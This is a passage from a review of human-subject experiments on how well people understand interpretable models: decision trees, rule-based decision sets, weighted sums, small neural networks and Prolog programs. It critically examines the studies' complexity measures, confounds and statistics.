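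The simplest score did best. This is consistent with the finding that path length matters more than the number of leaves, because people rated whole trees, where they could see all the leaves, whereas someone classifying a particular animal follows only one path. Designers should therefore keep the number of leaves down if they expect people to study and discuss the entire model, and care more about the average path length if they expect people to look up individual cases.

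Eleven trees are too few to rank the scores with much confidence. If they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.90 would run from about 0.65 to 0.97, but the researchers made many of the trees by modifying the others. The new scores also do poorly on the pair of nine-leaf trees with different depths. Unweighted $c_1$ is 18 for the shallower tree and 24 for the deeper one, but participants on average saw almost no difference. When weighted by the share of animals, $c_1$ is instead lower for the deeper tree, at about 1.7 compared with 2 for the shallower one.

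The survey also can't separate the effect of the number of tests on a path from the effect of the number of features tested. The two numbers are the same in its animal trees, because testing a yes-or-no feature twice on one path would be redundant. With numerical features, they can be very different. A path in a robot's tree might test whether the battery is below 80%, then below 50%, then below 20%, which is three tests of one feature. *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* proposes scoring trees by the average number of features needed to explain a classification, with fewer being better. Three tests of one feature could be easier than tests of three different features, since the reader only has to look up the battery level once, but the animal questions provide no evidence on this.

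### Choosing features that people know

Piltaver and colleagues changed the shape of trees and kept the subject simple, while Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2019), in *TREPAN Reloaded*, changed which features the trees tested. They extended TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a trained neural network. Their version also uses an ontology, a formal description of a subject that records which concepts are more general than others. They expected trees that test more general concepts to be easier to understand.

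Like many tree-learning algorithms, TREPAN chooses tests by information gain, which measures how much a test reduces uncertainty about the output. The new version reduces the gain of specific features. For a feature $X$ in the ontology,

$$IC(X) = 1 - \frac{\log(\text{number of concepts that } X \text{ covers})}{\log(\text{number of concepts in the ontology})}$$

and the algorithm multiplies the gain by $1 - IC(X)$. In an example with 13 concepts, "loan applicant" covers only two, so $IC$ is 0.73 and the feature keeps 27% of its gain. A very general concept keeps nearly all of it. A feature that isn't in the ontology gets a gain of zero.

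The researchers built trees for two topics, loan applications and heart disease. For each topic they made trees of three sizes, with up to 30 tests in the largest, and each size had an ordinary and an ontology-guided version. The 63 participants were friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 of them had a doctorate. Each participant saw the six trees for one topic.

In the classification task, participants received a full description of a case and chose one of two outputs. In the inspection task, they judged whether a statement such as "You are a male; your level of education affects your eligibility for a loan." was true. They were verifying a counterfactual claim, because the statement is about whether changing one feature could change the output. Participants could see the tree while they worked, and timing started when it appeared.

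| | Ordinary trees | Ontology-guided trees |
|---|---|---|
| Classification: correct | 87% | 94% |
| Classification: mean time | 43.3 s | 24.3 s |
| Inspection: correct | 78% | 90% |
| Inspection: mean time | 35.9 s | 26.6 s |

Participants were also more confident with the ontology-guided trees and rated them easier to understand. After a correction for guessing, the inspection scores are about 56% with ordinary trees and 80% with the guided ones, a larger gain than in the uncorrected scores.

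The 19-second saving on classification is less certain. The times for ordinary trees had a standard deviation of 61 seconds around a mean of 43, so a few extremely slow answers must have pulled the mean up. The main analysis used the logarithm of response time, which reduces the influence of such answers, and people were still significantly faster with the guided trees.

The reason the guided trees worked better is less clear. They were about 3% simpler for heart disease and 9% simpler for loans, according to a score that Confalonieri and colleagues based on the results of the animal survey. The analysis accounted for this score, so overall complexity is unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the researchers don't report each question's path length, the most important factor in the animal survey. Because the two versions tested different features, a guided tree may have answered the same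 question in fewer steps. Familiar concepts and shorter paths are both plausible reasons, and the experiment doesn't distinguish them.

With this improvement, fidelity (the share of cases in which a tree gives the same output as the neural network) fell by only 0.1 percentage points for loans and 1.1 for heart disease. The loan trees' accuracy in predicting the actual outcomes also fell, from 86.0% to 82.8%.

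Confalonieri and colleagues also found that people were significantly less accurate with more complex trees, which the animal survey had not found. Their trees were larger and the topics less familiar, so participants had more chances to make mistakes. The drop in accuracy makes it more likely that the high scores on the animal trees came from easy questions, and less likely that complexity only slows people down.

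### Learning a tree instead of consulting it

People sometimes learn from a tree and then classify cases themselves. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, looked for the best set of rules to teach. More rules contain more knowledge, but too many overload the learner.

The researchers first used decision trees to train people to recognise cases of suspected cancer that needed further testing. People's understanding of a tree correlated with its characteristics. The researchers used these results to train a machine-learning model that predicts how well people will understand a tree, then used its predictions to select trees. They tested this method on data about Crohn's disease and reported a significant improvement in both understanding and classification performance. The abstract doesn't include the size of the improvement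 or whether the tree stayed in view while people classified new cases.

*Interactive Summarization and Exploration of Top Aggregate Query Answers* (2018) includes a study in which people sorted database records into categories using patterns taken from a decision tree. They were fairly accurate while they could see the patterns, but significantly less accurate when they had to rely on memory.

Having to remember a tree probably also changes which of its properties matter. When the tree is on the screen, a reader can ignore every leaf off the path, so a large tree is little harder to use than a small one as long as the common cases have short paths. Someone who has to reproduce the tree from memory must have learned all of it, so the number of leaves may matter more than the length of any one path.

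## Decision sets with different numbers of lines, terms and defined concepts

The rules in a decision set have no order, so the reader has to search for the one that fits the input, whereas someone reading a decision tree can ignore everything off the input's path. Lage and colleagues measured which properties of a decision set slow this search down. Concepts defined within the rules slowed people the most, adding about six seconds each. Each extra rule added about one second, and repeating the same conditions in several rules did not reliably slow people down. The researchers were surprised that people were slower when a concept had a name than when the rules spelled it out every time.

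Most of the same researchers had run a similar series of experiments a year earlier, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018). Those experiments tested only verification. The two studies' results mostly match on what slows people down, but differ on whether complexity also leads to mistakes.

### One alien, three questions

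All the questions were about aliens. In the recipe setting, a machine-learning system had supposedly worked out which foods each alien likes in which circumstances, for example at the weekend or when it is laughing. In the clinical setting, the system had worked out which drugs suit an alien's symptoms. The researchers wanted one setting in which a mistake would be unpleasant and another in which it could be fatal. They also wanted a subject that nobody knows anything about. This meant people could not answer from what they already knew, whereas in the animal survey they could recognise a mammal without using the tree.

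The researchers wrote the decision sets by hand to resemble ones that an algorithm might learn. Here is a small invented example in the same style, for an alien that is laughing on a rainy weekend:

```
OBSERVATIONS
weekend, raining, laughing

PREFERENCES
weekend and raining and laughing  →  vegetables and grains
weekend and raining and anxious   →  fruit or dairy
snowing and laughing              →  spices and grains

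DICTIONARY
vegetables: carrots, spinach      grains: rice, bagels
fruit: apples, grapes             dairy: milk, yoghurt
spices: pepper, cumin
```

In the simulation task, the participant has to recommend something that would satisfy the alien. Only the first rule matches, so the answer is vegetables and grains.

In the verification task, the participant also sees a recommended meal, such as spinach and rice, and says whether it would satisfy the alien. It would, because spinach is a vegetable and rice is a grain.

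The counterfactual task adds a change to one observation and asks whether the alien's satisfaction with the meal would change. If "anxious" replaces "laughing", only the second rule matches, and the spinach and rice contain no fruit or dairy, so the answer is yes. This is slightly different from asking whether the model's output changes. A plate of cumin would fail under both rules, so the correct answer for that meal would be "no change", even though the alien now wants different food.

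### What the researchers varied

| Experiment | What varied | What stayed the same | Questions per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2, 5 or 10 lines; 2 or 5 output terms | Each observation appeared 3 times | 18 |
| Chunks | 1, 3 or 5 chunks; explicit or implicit | 4 lines plus any definitions; 3 output terms | 18 |
| Repetition | Observations appeared 2, 3, 4 or 5 times | 6 lines; 3 output terms | 12 |

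A line is one rule. The output terms are the items to the right of the arrow, so "vegetables and grains" counts as two. The repetition experiment had four settings and three tasks, which makes 12 questions. The technical report gives that number, but the conference paper gives 15.

The experiments had no trees, so they did not test tree depth. The researchers also did not set out to test longer conditions on the left of the arrow. They reasoned that people can scan the conditions for the words they need but have to read the whole output. The output is a single term for most classifiers and for a robot whose rules each name one action, so the added difficulty of longer outputs rarely arises.

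These two versions of an invented decision set have the same meaning, but only the first gives a name to the cognitive chunk "coughing or sleepy":

```
EXPLICIT
coughing or sleepy                →  gloomy
weekend and gloomy                →  fruit or dairy
raining and gloomy                →  spices

IMPLICIT
weekend and (coughing or sleepy)  →  fruit or dairy
raining and (coughing or sleepy)  →  spices
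```

The researchers wrote one decision set for each combination of experimental conditions, which makes six for size, six for chunks and four for repetition. They used each set once per task with the words shuffled, and the recipe and clinical versions had the same logical structures. The results therefore come from very few decision sets, although many people took part. If one of the two ten-line sets happened to be awkward, that would look like an effect of length in both the recipe and the clinical results, so agreement between them cannot rule this out.

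### Who took part

The researchers ran each of the three experiments in two settings, making six experiments in all. They recruited 150 people for each of the six through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Nobody took part in more than one. Participants earned $3, and the experiments took 19 minutes on average.

After a tutorial, participants answered three practice questions, one for each task. Those who made a mistake got three more. The analysis left out anyone who didn't get all three questions right in either set, and six people who spent more than five minutes on one question. That left 367 of the 900 recruits, or 41%.

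Lage and colleagues defend this filter by saying that real users of such models would have training. In the technical report, they add that it removed many recruits who were rushing through to collect their payment. Both points are reasonable, but the results describe people who could work with "and" and "or" after a short tutorial, and the response times come only from questions they answered correctly. An average member of the public would probably need longer.

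### The cost in seconds

The researchers used linear regression to estimate how many seconds each extra line, term, chunk or repetition added. Multiplying these estimates by the range that the experiment covered gives the cost of going from the smallest setting to the largest:

| Change | Recipe | Clinical | Range | Total, recipe | Total, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s* | 2 to 10 | 8 s | 9 s |
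| One more output term | 1.6 s | 2.4 s* | 2 to 5 | 5 s | 7 s |
| One more chunk | 5.9 s* | 6.0 s* | 1 to 5 | 24 s | 24 s |
| Naming the chunks | 7.9 s* | 13.0 s* | – | 8 s | 13 s |
| One more repetition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s | 2 to 5 | 3 s | 6 s |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant effect. The researchers ran 66 tests, enough that a few would give p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. They therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests and here lowers it to about 0.0008.

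The researchers conclude that chunks matter most, then size, then repetition. This ranking compares results from different groups of people, although in a footnote to the conference paper they justify recruiting the groups one after another by saying that they make no direct comparisons between experiments. The gap between 24 seconds and 9 is probably too large to be due to who signed up. It is less clear whether lines or output terms matter more, since each extra term adds more time than each extra line, but the experiment added eight lines and only three terms.

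A more serious problem with comparing chunks and lines is that the researchers made sure participants needed every chunk to reach the answer, while most of the extra lines were irrelevant to the question. Each of the alien's three observations appeared three times regardless of the set's length, so a ten-line set had only nine mentions, and at least one line contained none of them. Six seconds is therefore the time added by a chunk that the reader has to work out, while one second is mostly the time it takes to skim past a rule. Similarly, in the tree experiments, an extra test on the path slowed people more reliably than extra leaves elsewhere. A chunk that a question doesn't involve might add no more time than an irrelevant line.

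### Repeated conditions and overlapping rules

The effect of repetition is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are wide enough that going from two appearances to five could add no time, or as much as 10 seconds in the recipe setting and 15 in the clinical one. Narayanan and colleagues had found a significant increase of 2.4 seconds per repetition in the recipe setting.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm for learning decision sets tries to minimise overlap between rules, meaning inputs that match more than one rule. Lage and colleagues describe this as equivalent to minimising repetition. Because repetition had only a small effect, they suggest that designers should worry more about length and about how a model introduces new concepts.

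But overlap and repetition are different, and reducing one can increase the other. The warehouse robot's decision set repeats "distance ≥ 1 m" in three of its four rules so that none of the three conflicts with STOP. If readers handle repetition easily, that is a reason to let an algorithm remove harmful overlaps, even if some conditions then appear more often.

### How stable the costs are

Narayanan and colleagues used 2, 6 or 10 lines, one to five chunks, and observations that appeared one to five times. Their estimates for verification, next to the later ones for all three tasks together, were:

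| Seconds added by | 2018, recipe | 2018, clinical | 2019, recipe | 2019, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8 | 3.3 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more output term | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more chunk | 8.4 | 4.6 | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming the chunks | 15.3 | 11.8 | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition | 2.4 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |

Every effect had the same direction in both years, but each extra line added about three times as much time in 2018. Going from two lines to ten added 26 seconds in the clinical setting, more than the 18 seconds added by going from one chunk to five. Whether chunks have a larger effect than size therefore depends on the experiment.

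Extra lines slowed people down much less in the later study, and it isn't clear why. That study fixed how often each observation appeared, which made most extra lines easy to skip. If the added lines in 2018 mentioned the alien's observations more often, people would have had to read more of them properly. The later estimates also average over three tasks, and verification might be more sensitive to length than the other two.

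A designer could reasonably use these results to decide what to simplify first, but it would be much riskier to use them to predict how many seconds a particular twelve-line model will take someone.

### Recipe or clinical?

According to the text of Lage and colleagues' technical report, the number of lines and the number of output terms significantly affected response time only in the recipe setting. In the report's table, however, these effects are significant only in the clinical setting. The clinical p-values are about 0.00001 for lines and 0.00007 for terms, well below the corrected threshold, while the recipe p-values are 0.003 and 0.038, both above it. The conference version has the same sentence and numbers, so it doesn't resolve the discrepancy.

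The table is right. A shorter 2018 workshop paper by Lage and colleagues covers only the recipe experiments. Its estimates are 1.01 seconds per line (p = 0.003) and 1.57 seconds per output term (p = 0.038). These match the recipe column of the later papers, as do the numbers of participants.

The recipe and clinical settings seem to be swapped throughout the text. It also reports that people rated written-out chunks as easier only in the recipe setting, and that this was the setting where counterfactual questions in the chunk experiment did not take significantly longer to answer than simulation questions. It reports the inconclusive verification result in the size experiment for the clinical setting. The table has the opposite setting in each case.

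The effects of lines and output terms passed the corrected significance threshold only in the clinical setting. This is weak evidence that high stakes change how people read rules, because the estimated effects were similar in the two settings and both recipe effects would have been significant without the correction.

### Why names slowed people down

In both studies, people took 8 to 15 seconds longer when recurring conditions had names. The researchers had expected the names to help, as they do when programmers name recurring conditions to make code easier to read.

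Suppose an alien is coughing at the weekend, and the reader has the invented "gloomy" rules from earlier. With the implicit version, the reader searches once for a line that contains both observations and finds the first one. The explicit version names the chunk, so the reader has to search twice, first for "coughing", to learn that this alien is gloomy, and then for a rule about gloomy aliens. Two rules mention "gloomy", so the reader also has to check which one fits.

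Lage and colleagues suggest that the definitions made the decision set harder to scan, or that people would rather work through one long line than two short ones. Some of the extra time could also come from the line that each definition adds. The experiment had three chunks on average, so naming them added three lines. At the 2019 rate of about one second per line, that explains 3 or 4 of the 8 to 13 extra seconds. At the 2018 rate it would explain 10 or 11 of the 12 to 15, although Narayanan and colleagues judged that the effect was larger than the added lines alone would produce. Readers also have to read the definitions, whereas they can skip most other added lines.

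*An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (Yuan, Nov and Bertini, 2021) tested visual alternatives to the usual plain list of rules. Some design factors strongly affected how efficiently people processed the rules but had little effect on accuracy. This makes the scanning explanation more plausible, but it isn't direct evidence about names. Lage and colleagues propose highlighting the alien's observations wherever they appear in the rules. If names still slowed people down with highlighting, difficulty finding the observations would probably not be the cause. Highlighting wouldn't help with the second search, though, because the reader is then looking for the name, not an observation.

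Several features of the experiments also made names less useful than they might be elsewhere:

- The rules used each name only twice, so people had little chance to recover the time they spent on the definition.
- Each question was about a new alien, so learning a definition for one question didn't help with the next.
- The names could be arbitrary. In one of Narayanan and colleagues' examples, "windy" means that the alien is checking the news or coughing.
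- The rules stayed on the screen. The researchers based their interest in chunks partly on the psychologist George Miller's work on memory, which found that people can hold more in mind when they group it into familiar units. "CIAFBINSA" is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA. But participants didn't have to remember the rules, and the names were not familiar.

The warehouse robot's `needs_charge` is different because the name roughly describes what the condition is for, and an engineer who works with the program every day only has to learn it once. Lage and colleagues note that recognisable sub-rules can sometimes shorten response times in logic programs. Their own result is a good reason not to assume that names help, but it doesn't show that models should never use them.

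The regression also estimates a single effect for naming, however many chunks there are. It therefore cannot show whether five names are worse than one, which matters when deciding how many concepts to define.

### Did complexity cause mistakes?

In the 2019 study, none of the structural factors significantly changed accuracy. The strongest hint of an effect was for longer outputs. The estimates imply that, in both settings, people who got 90% of questions right with two output terms would get about 86% right with five. The p-values for the two settings were 0.011 and 0.077, both above the corrected significance threshold.

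The researchers attributed this to telling participants to put accuracy before speed. Narayanan and colleagues had given the same explanation, and added that they had already used practice questions to screen out the people most likely to make mistakes.

The 2018 experiments partly test both ideas, because they used the same instruction and a similar filter. Complexity still had significant effects on accuracy in the clinical setting, where people made more mistakes when there were more lines and fewer when there were more chunks. This suggests that neither the instruction nor the filter reliably keeps complexity from affecting accuracy.

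Narayanan and colleagues describe the accuracy analysis as a logistic regression, in which the weights are changes in log-odds, but their figures are consistent with an ordinary linear regression. The p-value for lines implies a standard error of about 0.004, and a logistic regression on 73 people answering 12 questions each could not produce one below about 0.02. If the regression was linear, the weight of −0.017 means that each extra line lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, or about 14 points between two lines and ten.

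The 2019 experiments had enough data to detect a drop as large as the one in 2018. Their clinical estimate was a slight improvement in accuracy with more lines, and its confidence interval excludes a decline that steep. Something other than the instruction, which was the same in both years, must have kept accuracy from falling as much in the later experiments.

The instruction may still matter. In Lage and colleagues' pilot studies, people were much less accurate when asked to answer quickly or within a time limit. This shows that people give up accuracy when they have to hurry, but not that they give up more of it on complex rules, as the researchers' explanation requires.

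The filter is a better explanation for the difference between the years. Narayanan and colleagues kept 452 of 600 recruits (75%), while the study a year later kept 41%. Their practice questions covered only verification, but people in the later study also had to answer a simulation question and a counterfactual question correctly. Those who passed the harder test were probably better at this kind of reasoning, and so less likely to make mistakes as the rules got longer. Lage and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have raised accuracy.

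This only compares two studies, and they differed in other ways, since the later one had new decision sets and mixed three tasks together. The researchers could check the filter's effect more directly by looking at the answers of the people they left out, because everyone in the 2018 study completed all the questions. But many of those people were apparently clicking through for the money, so the researchers would learn little about the rules from their mistakes.

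Neither explanation accounts for the 2018 finding that each extra chunk raised people's accuracy by about 4 points. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that a harder problem may make people think more slowly and carefully. Instead, a single confusing question with one chunk could have produced the whole trend, because the experiment had only one question for each combination of settings.

### Questions about a change

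The kind of question affected accuracy much more than the structure of the rules did. People answered counterfactual questions less accurately than simulation questions in all six of the 2019 experiments, and the difference was significant in five. If people got 90% of simulation questions right, the estimates imply that they would get 62% to 86% of counterfactual questions right, depending on the experiment.

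The real difference in understanding is probably larger. Counterfactual questions had two possible answers, so someone who guessed would be right half the time. In the simulation task, people had to tick the right combination of boxes, which is much harder by luck. Guessing may also be why people were significantly more accurate on verification than on simulation in one experiment, even though verification took longer.

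Counterfactual questions also took 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation questions. Lage and colleagues infer that people answering verification and counterfactual questions first simulated the model and then did the extra step. This fits the counterfactual task, which requires finding the matching rule, checking the meal against it, and then doing both again with the changed observation. An error in either round can make the final answer wrong.

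The order of the questions may have exaggerated how much faster simulation was than verification. Participants always saw a verification question, then a simulation question, then a counterfactual one. In the workshop paper, Lage and colleagues write that the three questions in each block had the same logical structure with different words. People had therefore just solved a similar problem when they reached the simulation question. Practice can't explain why counterfactual questions were harder, since those came last and should have benefited the most.

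Because the different kinds of complexity ranked in the same order on each task, Lage and colleagues suggest that future studies could save money by using only simulation questions. The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds, because their regressions estimate a single effect per line or chunk for all three tasks, and so assume that the effect is the same on each task without being able to test it. Their claim that the tasks agree is based on the similar shape of the graphs. Simulation questions may well be good enough for deciding which of two decision sets is easier to read, but a high score on them doesn't mean that people can work out what happens when an input changes. In the animal survey, similarly, students could nearly always classify an animal but often could not say what would put it in a different class.

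## Counting the operations a person must carry out

Operation count is the number of comparisons and arithmetic steps needed to compute one output. Unlike the number of leaves in a tree or lines in a rule set, it can be used to compare different kinds of model, such as a tree and a weighted sum. Friedler, Dutta Roy and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested it on decision trees, logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) and small neural networks. People took longer and made more mistakes when the count was higher, though the increase in mistakes was clear only for the trees.

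### Counting by hand

The loaded warehouse robot with a 15% battery and an obstacle 2.5 m away takes three comparisons in the tree: distance, battery, load.

A weighted sum of the same three inputs could decide whether the robot should drive to the charger. Suppose it does so when 60 − 2 × battery − 4 × distance − 30 × load is above 0, where load is 1 for a loaded robot and 0 otherwise. For the same robot, the calculation is:

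```
2 × 15  = 30       multiplication
4 × 2.5 = 10       multiplication
30 × 1  = 30       multiplication
60 − 30 = 30       subtraction
30 − 10 = 20       subtraction
20 − 30 = −10      subtraction
−10 > 0?  no       comparison
```

That makes seven operations, and it would be seven for any other input. With $n$ inputs, the count is $2n + 1$.

The number of operations needed to trace a decision tree depends only on the path the input follows, so even a large tree can take few operations. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves takes ten comparisons for any input, while a weighted sum of ten inputs takes 21 operations, ten of them multiplications.

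Friedler and colleagues counted operations automatically. They rewrote the prediction code of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, so that they could log every arithmetic and true-or-false operation as it ran. In a tree, each test counts as three operations: looking up a value, checking whether the node is a leaf, and making the comparison. One of their trees takes 17 operations for an input with a path length of five, and 32 for an input with a path length of ten. Both figures fit the formula

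$$\text{operations} = 3 \times \text{path length} + 2$$

where the last two operations are for the leaf itself. The robot's three-test path would count as 11. Within trees, then, operation count is just path length in different units, and any finding about one is a finding about the other.

### Three models per person

The researchers recruited 1,000 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and required at least a high-school education. Each person received $3.50, and the study took about half an hour on average. The researchers analyzed only the responses of the 930 people who solved a simple addition problem and said they had answered to the best of their ability.

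Each participant saw one decision tree, one logistic regression and one neural network, in random order and each trained on a different dataset. The data were artificial, with inputs called a, b, c and so on, so nobody could use outside knowledge. The article gives the number of inputs as two, four or eight, but its example logistic regression form has five.

The tree was an ordinary diagram. For logistic regression, participants filled in a form. They multiplied each input by its weight, added up the results and a constant, and pasted a formula into Google to turn the total $t$ into a probability. If the probability was at least 0.5, the answer was "yes". Converting $t$ to a probability was unnecessary, because the probability is at least 0.5 exactly when $t$ is at least 0, but someone without the mathematical background would not know that.

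For the neural network, participants filled in a similar form for every node. The printed example has only two inputs but runs to three pages, with 18 multiplications, 18 additions and six comparisons with zero before the final formula. A logistic regression with two inputs needs two multiplications and two additions. (The article describes a network with one hidden layer of three nodes, but the example has two such layers.)

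After each answer, participants saw the same model with one input slightly changed and gave the new output. For the two arithmetic models, their earlier calculations stayed on the screen, but participants had no new form to fill in. The researchers ran the whole study twice because the first version displayed some of these earlier calculations incorrectly.

| Correct answers | Original input | Changed input | Both |
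|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Half of the correct answers were "yes", and the output changed in half of the pairs, so a person who guessed would get either question right about 50% of the time and both right about 25% of the time. Corrected for guessing, the scores on the original input are about 54% for trees, 27% for logistic regression and 20% for neural networks. People were significantly more accurate with trees than with either of the other models on both questions. They did significantly better with logistic regression than with the neural network only on the changed input, where the neural network score could not be distinguished from guessing.

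The trees did well even though three of the four datasets suited them badly. In those three, the boundary between "yes" and "no" was slanted, which is ideal for logistic regression but means a tree needs many more tests.

### Why the changed input was no harder in a tree

With trees, participants in this study did equally well on both questions, unlike those in Lage and colleagues' study, who had to compare two results. Here, participants only had to give the output for the new input, so they could ignore the original question and trace the tree again.

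In a workshop paper on the same experiment, also called *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues call the second question more complex because it involves understanding the effect of a change without rerunning the model. But participants could see the tree and easily rerun it.

With a weighted sum, a person can adjust the earlier total instead of recalculating it. Taking the load off the warehouse robot adds 30 to its total, raising it from −10 to 20 and changing the answer to "yes". This takes much less work than the original calculation, yet people were no more accurate on the second logistic regression question. Perhaps few of them noticed the shortcut. Those who did would have started from their own earlier total, which was often wrong.

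### How strong the relation is

Friedler and colleagues preregistered two predictions, that a higher operation count would mean slower answers and that it would mean lower accuracy. They assessed both by eye, using scatter plots with an ellipse around each type of model that covers 95% of the variation. The article's 15 statistical tests all compare a model's accuracy with guessing or with another model's. The article reports no correlation coefficient, no slope and no average time for each type of model, so the strength of either relation is unknown.

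In the plots, time rises with operation count on both questions, most clearly on the first. Accuracy falls clearly for trees but shows no clear trend for logistic regression and neural networks, possibly because the operation counts for those two models covered a narrower range.

The accuracy result therefore doesn't come only from differences between types of model. Those differences are, if anything, weaker evidence, because the operation counts for logistic regression and neural networks did not overlap. A lower score for neural networks could be due to the number of operations or to some other feature of them.

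Even among trees, the trend is less informative than it looks. Each point in the accuracy plots is the average for one question. About 31 people answered each of the 30 tree questions (a survey fault lost two others), so a point could easily be 15 percentage points too high or too low. The trees also came from four datasets. In the only dataset without a slanted boundary, the sign of a single input determined the answer, so one test should have been enough. The other trees had longer paths, but they also had more leaves and sometimes more inputs. Because the analysis pools all the trees, the fall in accuracy could be partly due to larger and more crowded diagrams. Comparing short and long paths within the same tree would settle whether it was.

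### Why accuracy fell here and not elsewhere

Longer paths did not significantly reduce accuracy when people classified animals. Lage and colleagues also found that complexity changed response time but not accuracy.

Arithmetic could explain the low scores for logistic regression and neural networks, but not the drop in accuracy as the number of operations rose. That drop occurred with the trees, which required no arithmetic.

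The models were probably harder to follow, because a path of ten tests on inputs called a and b, with values such as −80 and 200, gives people more chances to make a mistake than a few questions about feathers and fins. Accuracy also fell as complexity increased in Confalonieri and colleagues' larger trees.

Participants also differed a great deal. Lage and colleagues' practice questions removed more than half of their recruits. Friedler and colleagues excluded 7%, and solving an addition problem doesn't show that someone can read a tree. The scores suggest that many participants could not. If 54% followed the tree correctly on both questions and the rest guessed, about 66% would get both right, and 64% did. For logistic regression, the same calculation gives 45%, and the actual figure was 46%. Other explanations could also fit these numbers, but a practice test would have removed most of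 the people who were guessing.

Instructions may have mattered less. Lage and colleagues told people to put accuracy before speed, while Friedler and colleagues encouraged effort with a friendly greeting from a student on the research team. With trees, the questions that took longest had the most errors, the opposite of what we would expect if people made mistakes mainly by rushing some questions. People may still have given up partway through long paths, since they received the same payment either way.

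The most likely reasons are that the models were harder and the participants were recruited less selectively, but the experiments can't separate these two effects. The difference matters to an engineer choosing a tree, because long paths may only slow trained users down, while untrained users may start getting the wrong answer.

### What the count leaves out

An operation count gives every step the same weight, however hard it is, so multiplying −218 by a decimal counts the same as noticing that 0.5 m is less than 1 m. A two-input weighted sum needs five operations by a simple hand count, half as many as a ten-test path, but many people would rather follow the path.

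The count also ignores the effort of searching a decision set for the matching rule. Formatting can make rules easier to use without changing the number of operations. Lage and colleagues printed conditions in blue and outputs in orange because this made the rules easier to scan, and they found in pilot studies that people followed a list of rules more easily than the same rules written as paragraphs.

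Counting operations also misses the effects of names and negation. In the invented rules about gloomy aliens, checking every condition takes six checks whether or not "coughing or sleepy" has a name, yet names like this slowed people down. Negation had a large effect in the animal survey, but a reader checking "reptiles are aquatic" follows the same path to the same leaf as one checking "reptiles are not aquatic", so the count is the same.

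Finally, someone who has to remember intermediate results does more work than someone who can write them down. The forms for the neural network had a box for every result, and the results of each page were copied onto the next. Without those boxes, the number of operations would be the same, but hardly anyone could finish the calculation.

A designer could add corrections for all of these, but the right corrections may depend on the problem. *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior* used people's responses to choose between models, instead of a fixed measure such as sparsity or the number of operations. The results tended to favour different measures on different datasets.

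### When people skip the calculation

Counting operations also assumes that people carry them out. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked people to guess the price a linear model would predict for a New York apartment. The model used either two or eight inputs, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The researchers compared people's guesses on typical apartments, for which all four versions gave the same predictions.

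People who saw the weights of the two-input model guessed its output most accurately. Those who saw the weights of the eight-input model did worst, worse even than people who saw no weights and had to rely on examples. The largest gap in average error between groups was $129,000, for apartments with an average price of $1.2 million. The researchers had not predicted the poor result for the visible eight-input model, but it recurred in a second experiment with lower prices.

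Calculating the eight-input prediction takes eight multiplications and eight additions. Anyone who did them correctly would have been right apart from rounding, so most people evidently estimated instead. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that too much on the screen kept people from paying attention to the important parts. Counting operations correctly predicts that the eight-input model is harder than the two-input one, but it can't explain why people did better when they had no weights to calculate with.

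## Logic programs and short pieces of code

Named concepts slowed people down when they read decision sets. Some learning algorithms also define their own sub-rules in the programs they produce. These sub-rules had no general effect on how accurately students applied the programs, though one may have helped by cutting a program from eight rules to three. Ordinary code also has loops and variables that change, and experienced programmers took more than twice as long to work out a loop as to work out a set of nested tests.

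### Sub-rules invented by the learner

A logic program defines relations by means of rules. Here are four rules from a program in the language Prolog, with its symbols for "if" and "and" spelled out. They define a relation called `p`:

```
p(X,Y) if father(X,Z) and father(Z,Y)
p(X,Y) if father(X,Z) and mother(Z,Y)
p(X,Y) if mother(X,Z) and father(Z,Y)
p(X,Y) if mother(X,Z) and mother(Z,Y)
```

The first rule states that `p` holds between X and Y if X is the father of some person Z and Z is the father of Y. The other rules add other ways for `p` to hold, and all the rules together define `p` to mean that X is a grandparent of Y.

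In predicate invention, a learning algorithm defines a new relation that it can use in other rules:

```
p(X,Y)  if p1(X,Z) and p1(Z,Y)
p1(X,Y) if father(X,Y)
p1(X,Y) if mother(X,Y)
```

Here `p1` means "parent", but the algorithm doesn't know the word, so it uses an arbitrary label.

In *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, Schmid, Zeller and colleagues (2016) gave programs like these to 78 cognitive science students who had passed at least one Prolog course. Each student worked through four programs, two with `p1` and two without. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother" and ordinary first names, while others saw only codes such as `q1` and `ab`.

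Each program came with a family tree and seven questions. Five asked whether `p` held between two particular people, and two asked for everyone for whom it held. The program was shown again with the first question, so the task was forward simulation. The researchers define comprehensibility more strictly, requiring people to apply a program "after brief study and without further sight".

The sub-rule shortened some of the programs much more than others. The scores below are averages over all versions of each program, calculated from the published group averages:

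| Relation | Rules without / with `p1` | Conditions without / with `p1` | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 2 / 3 | 4 / 4 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 4 / 3 | 8 / 4 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 8 / 3 | 24 / 5 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 4 / 4 | 6 / 5 | 4.2 |

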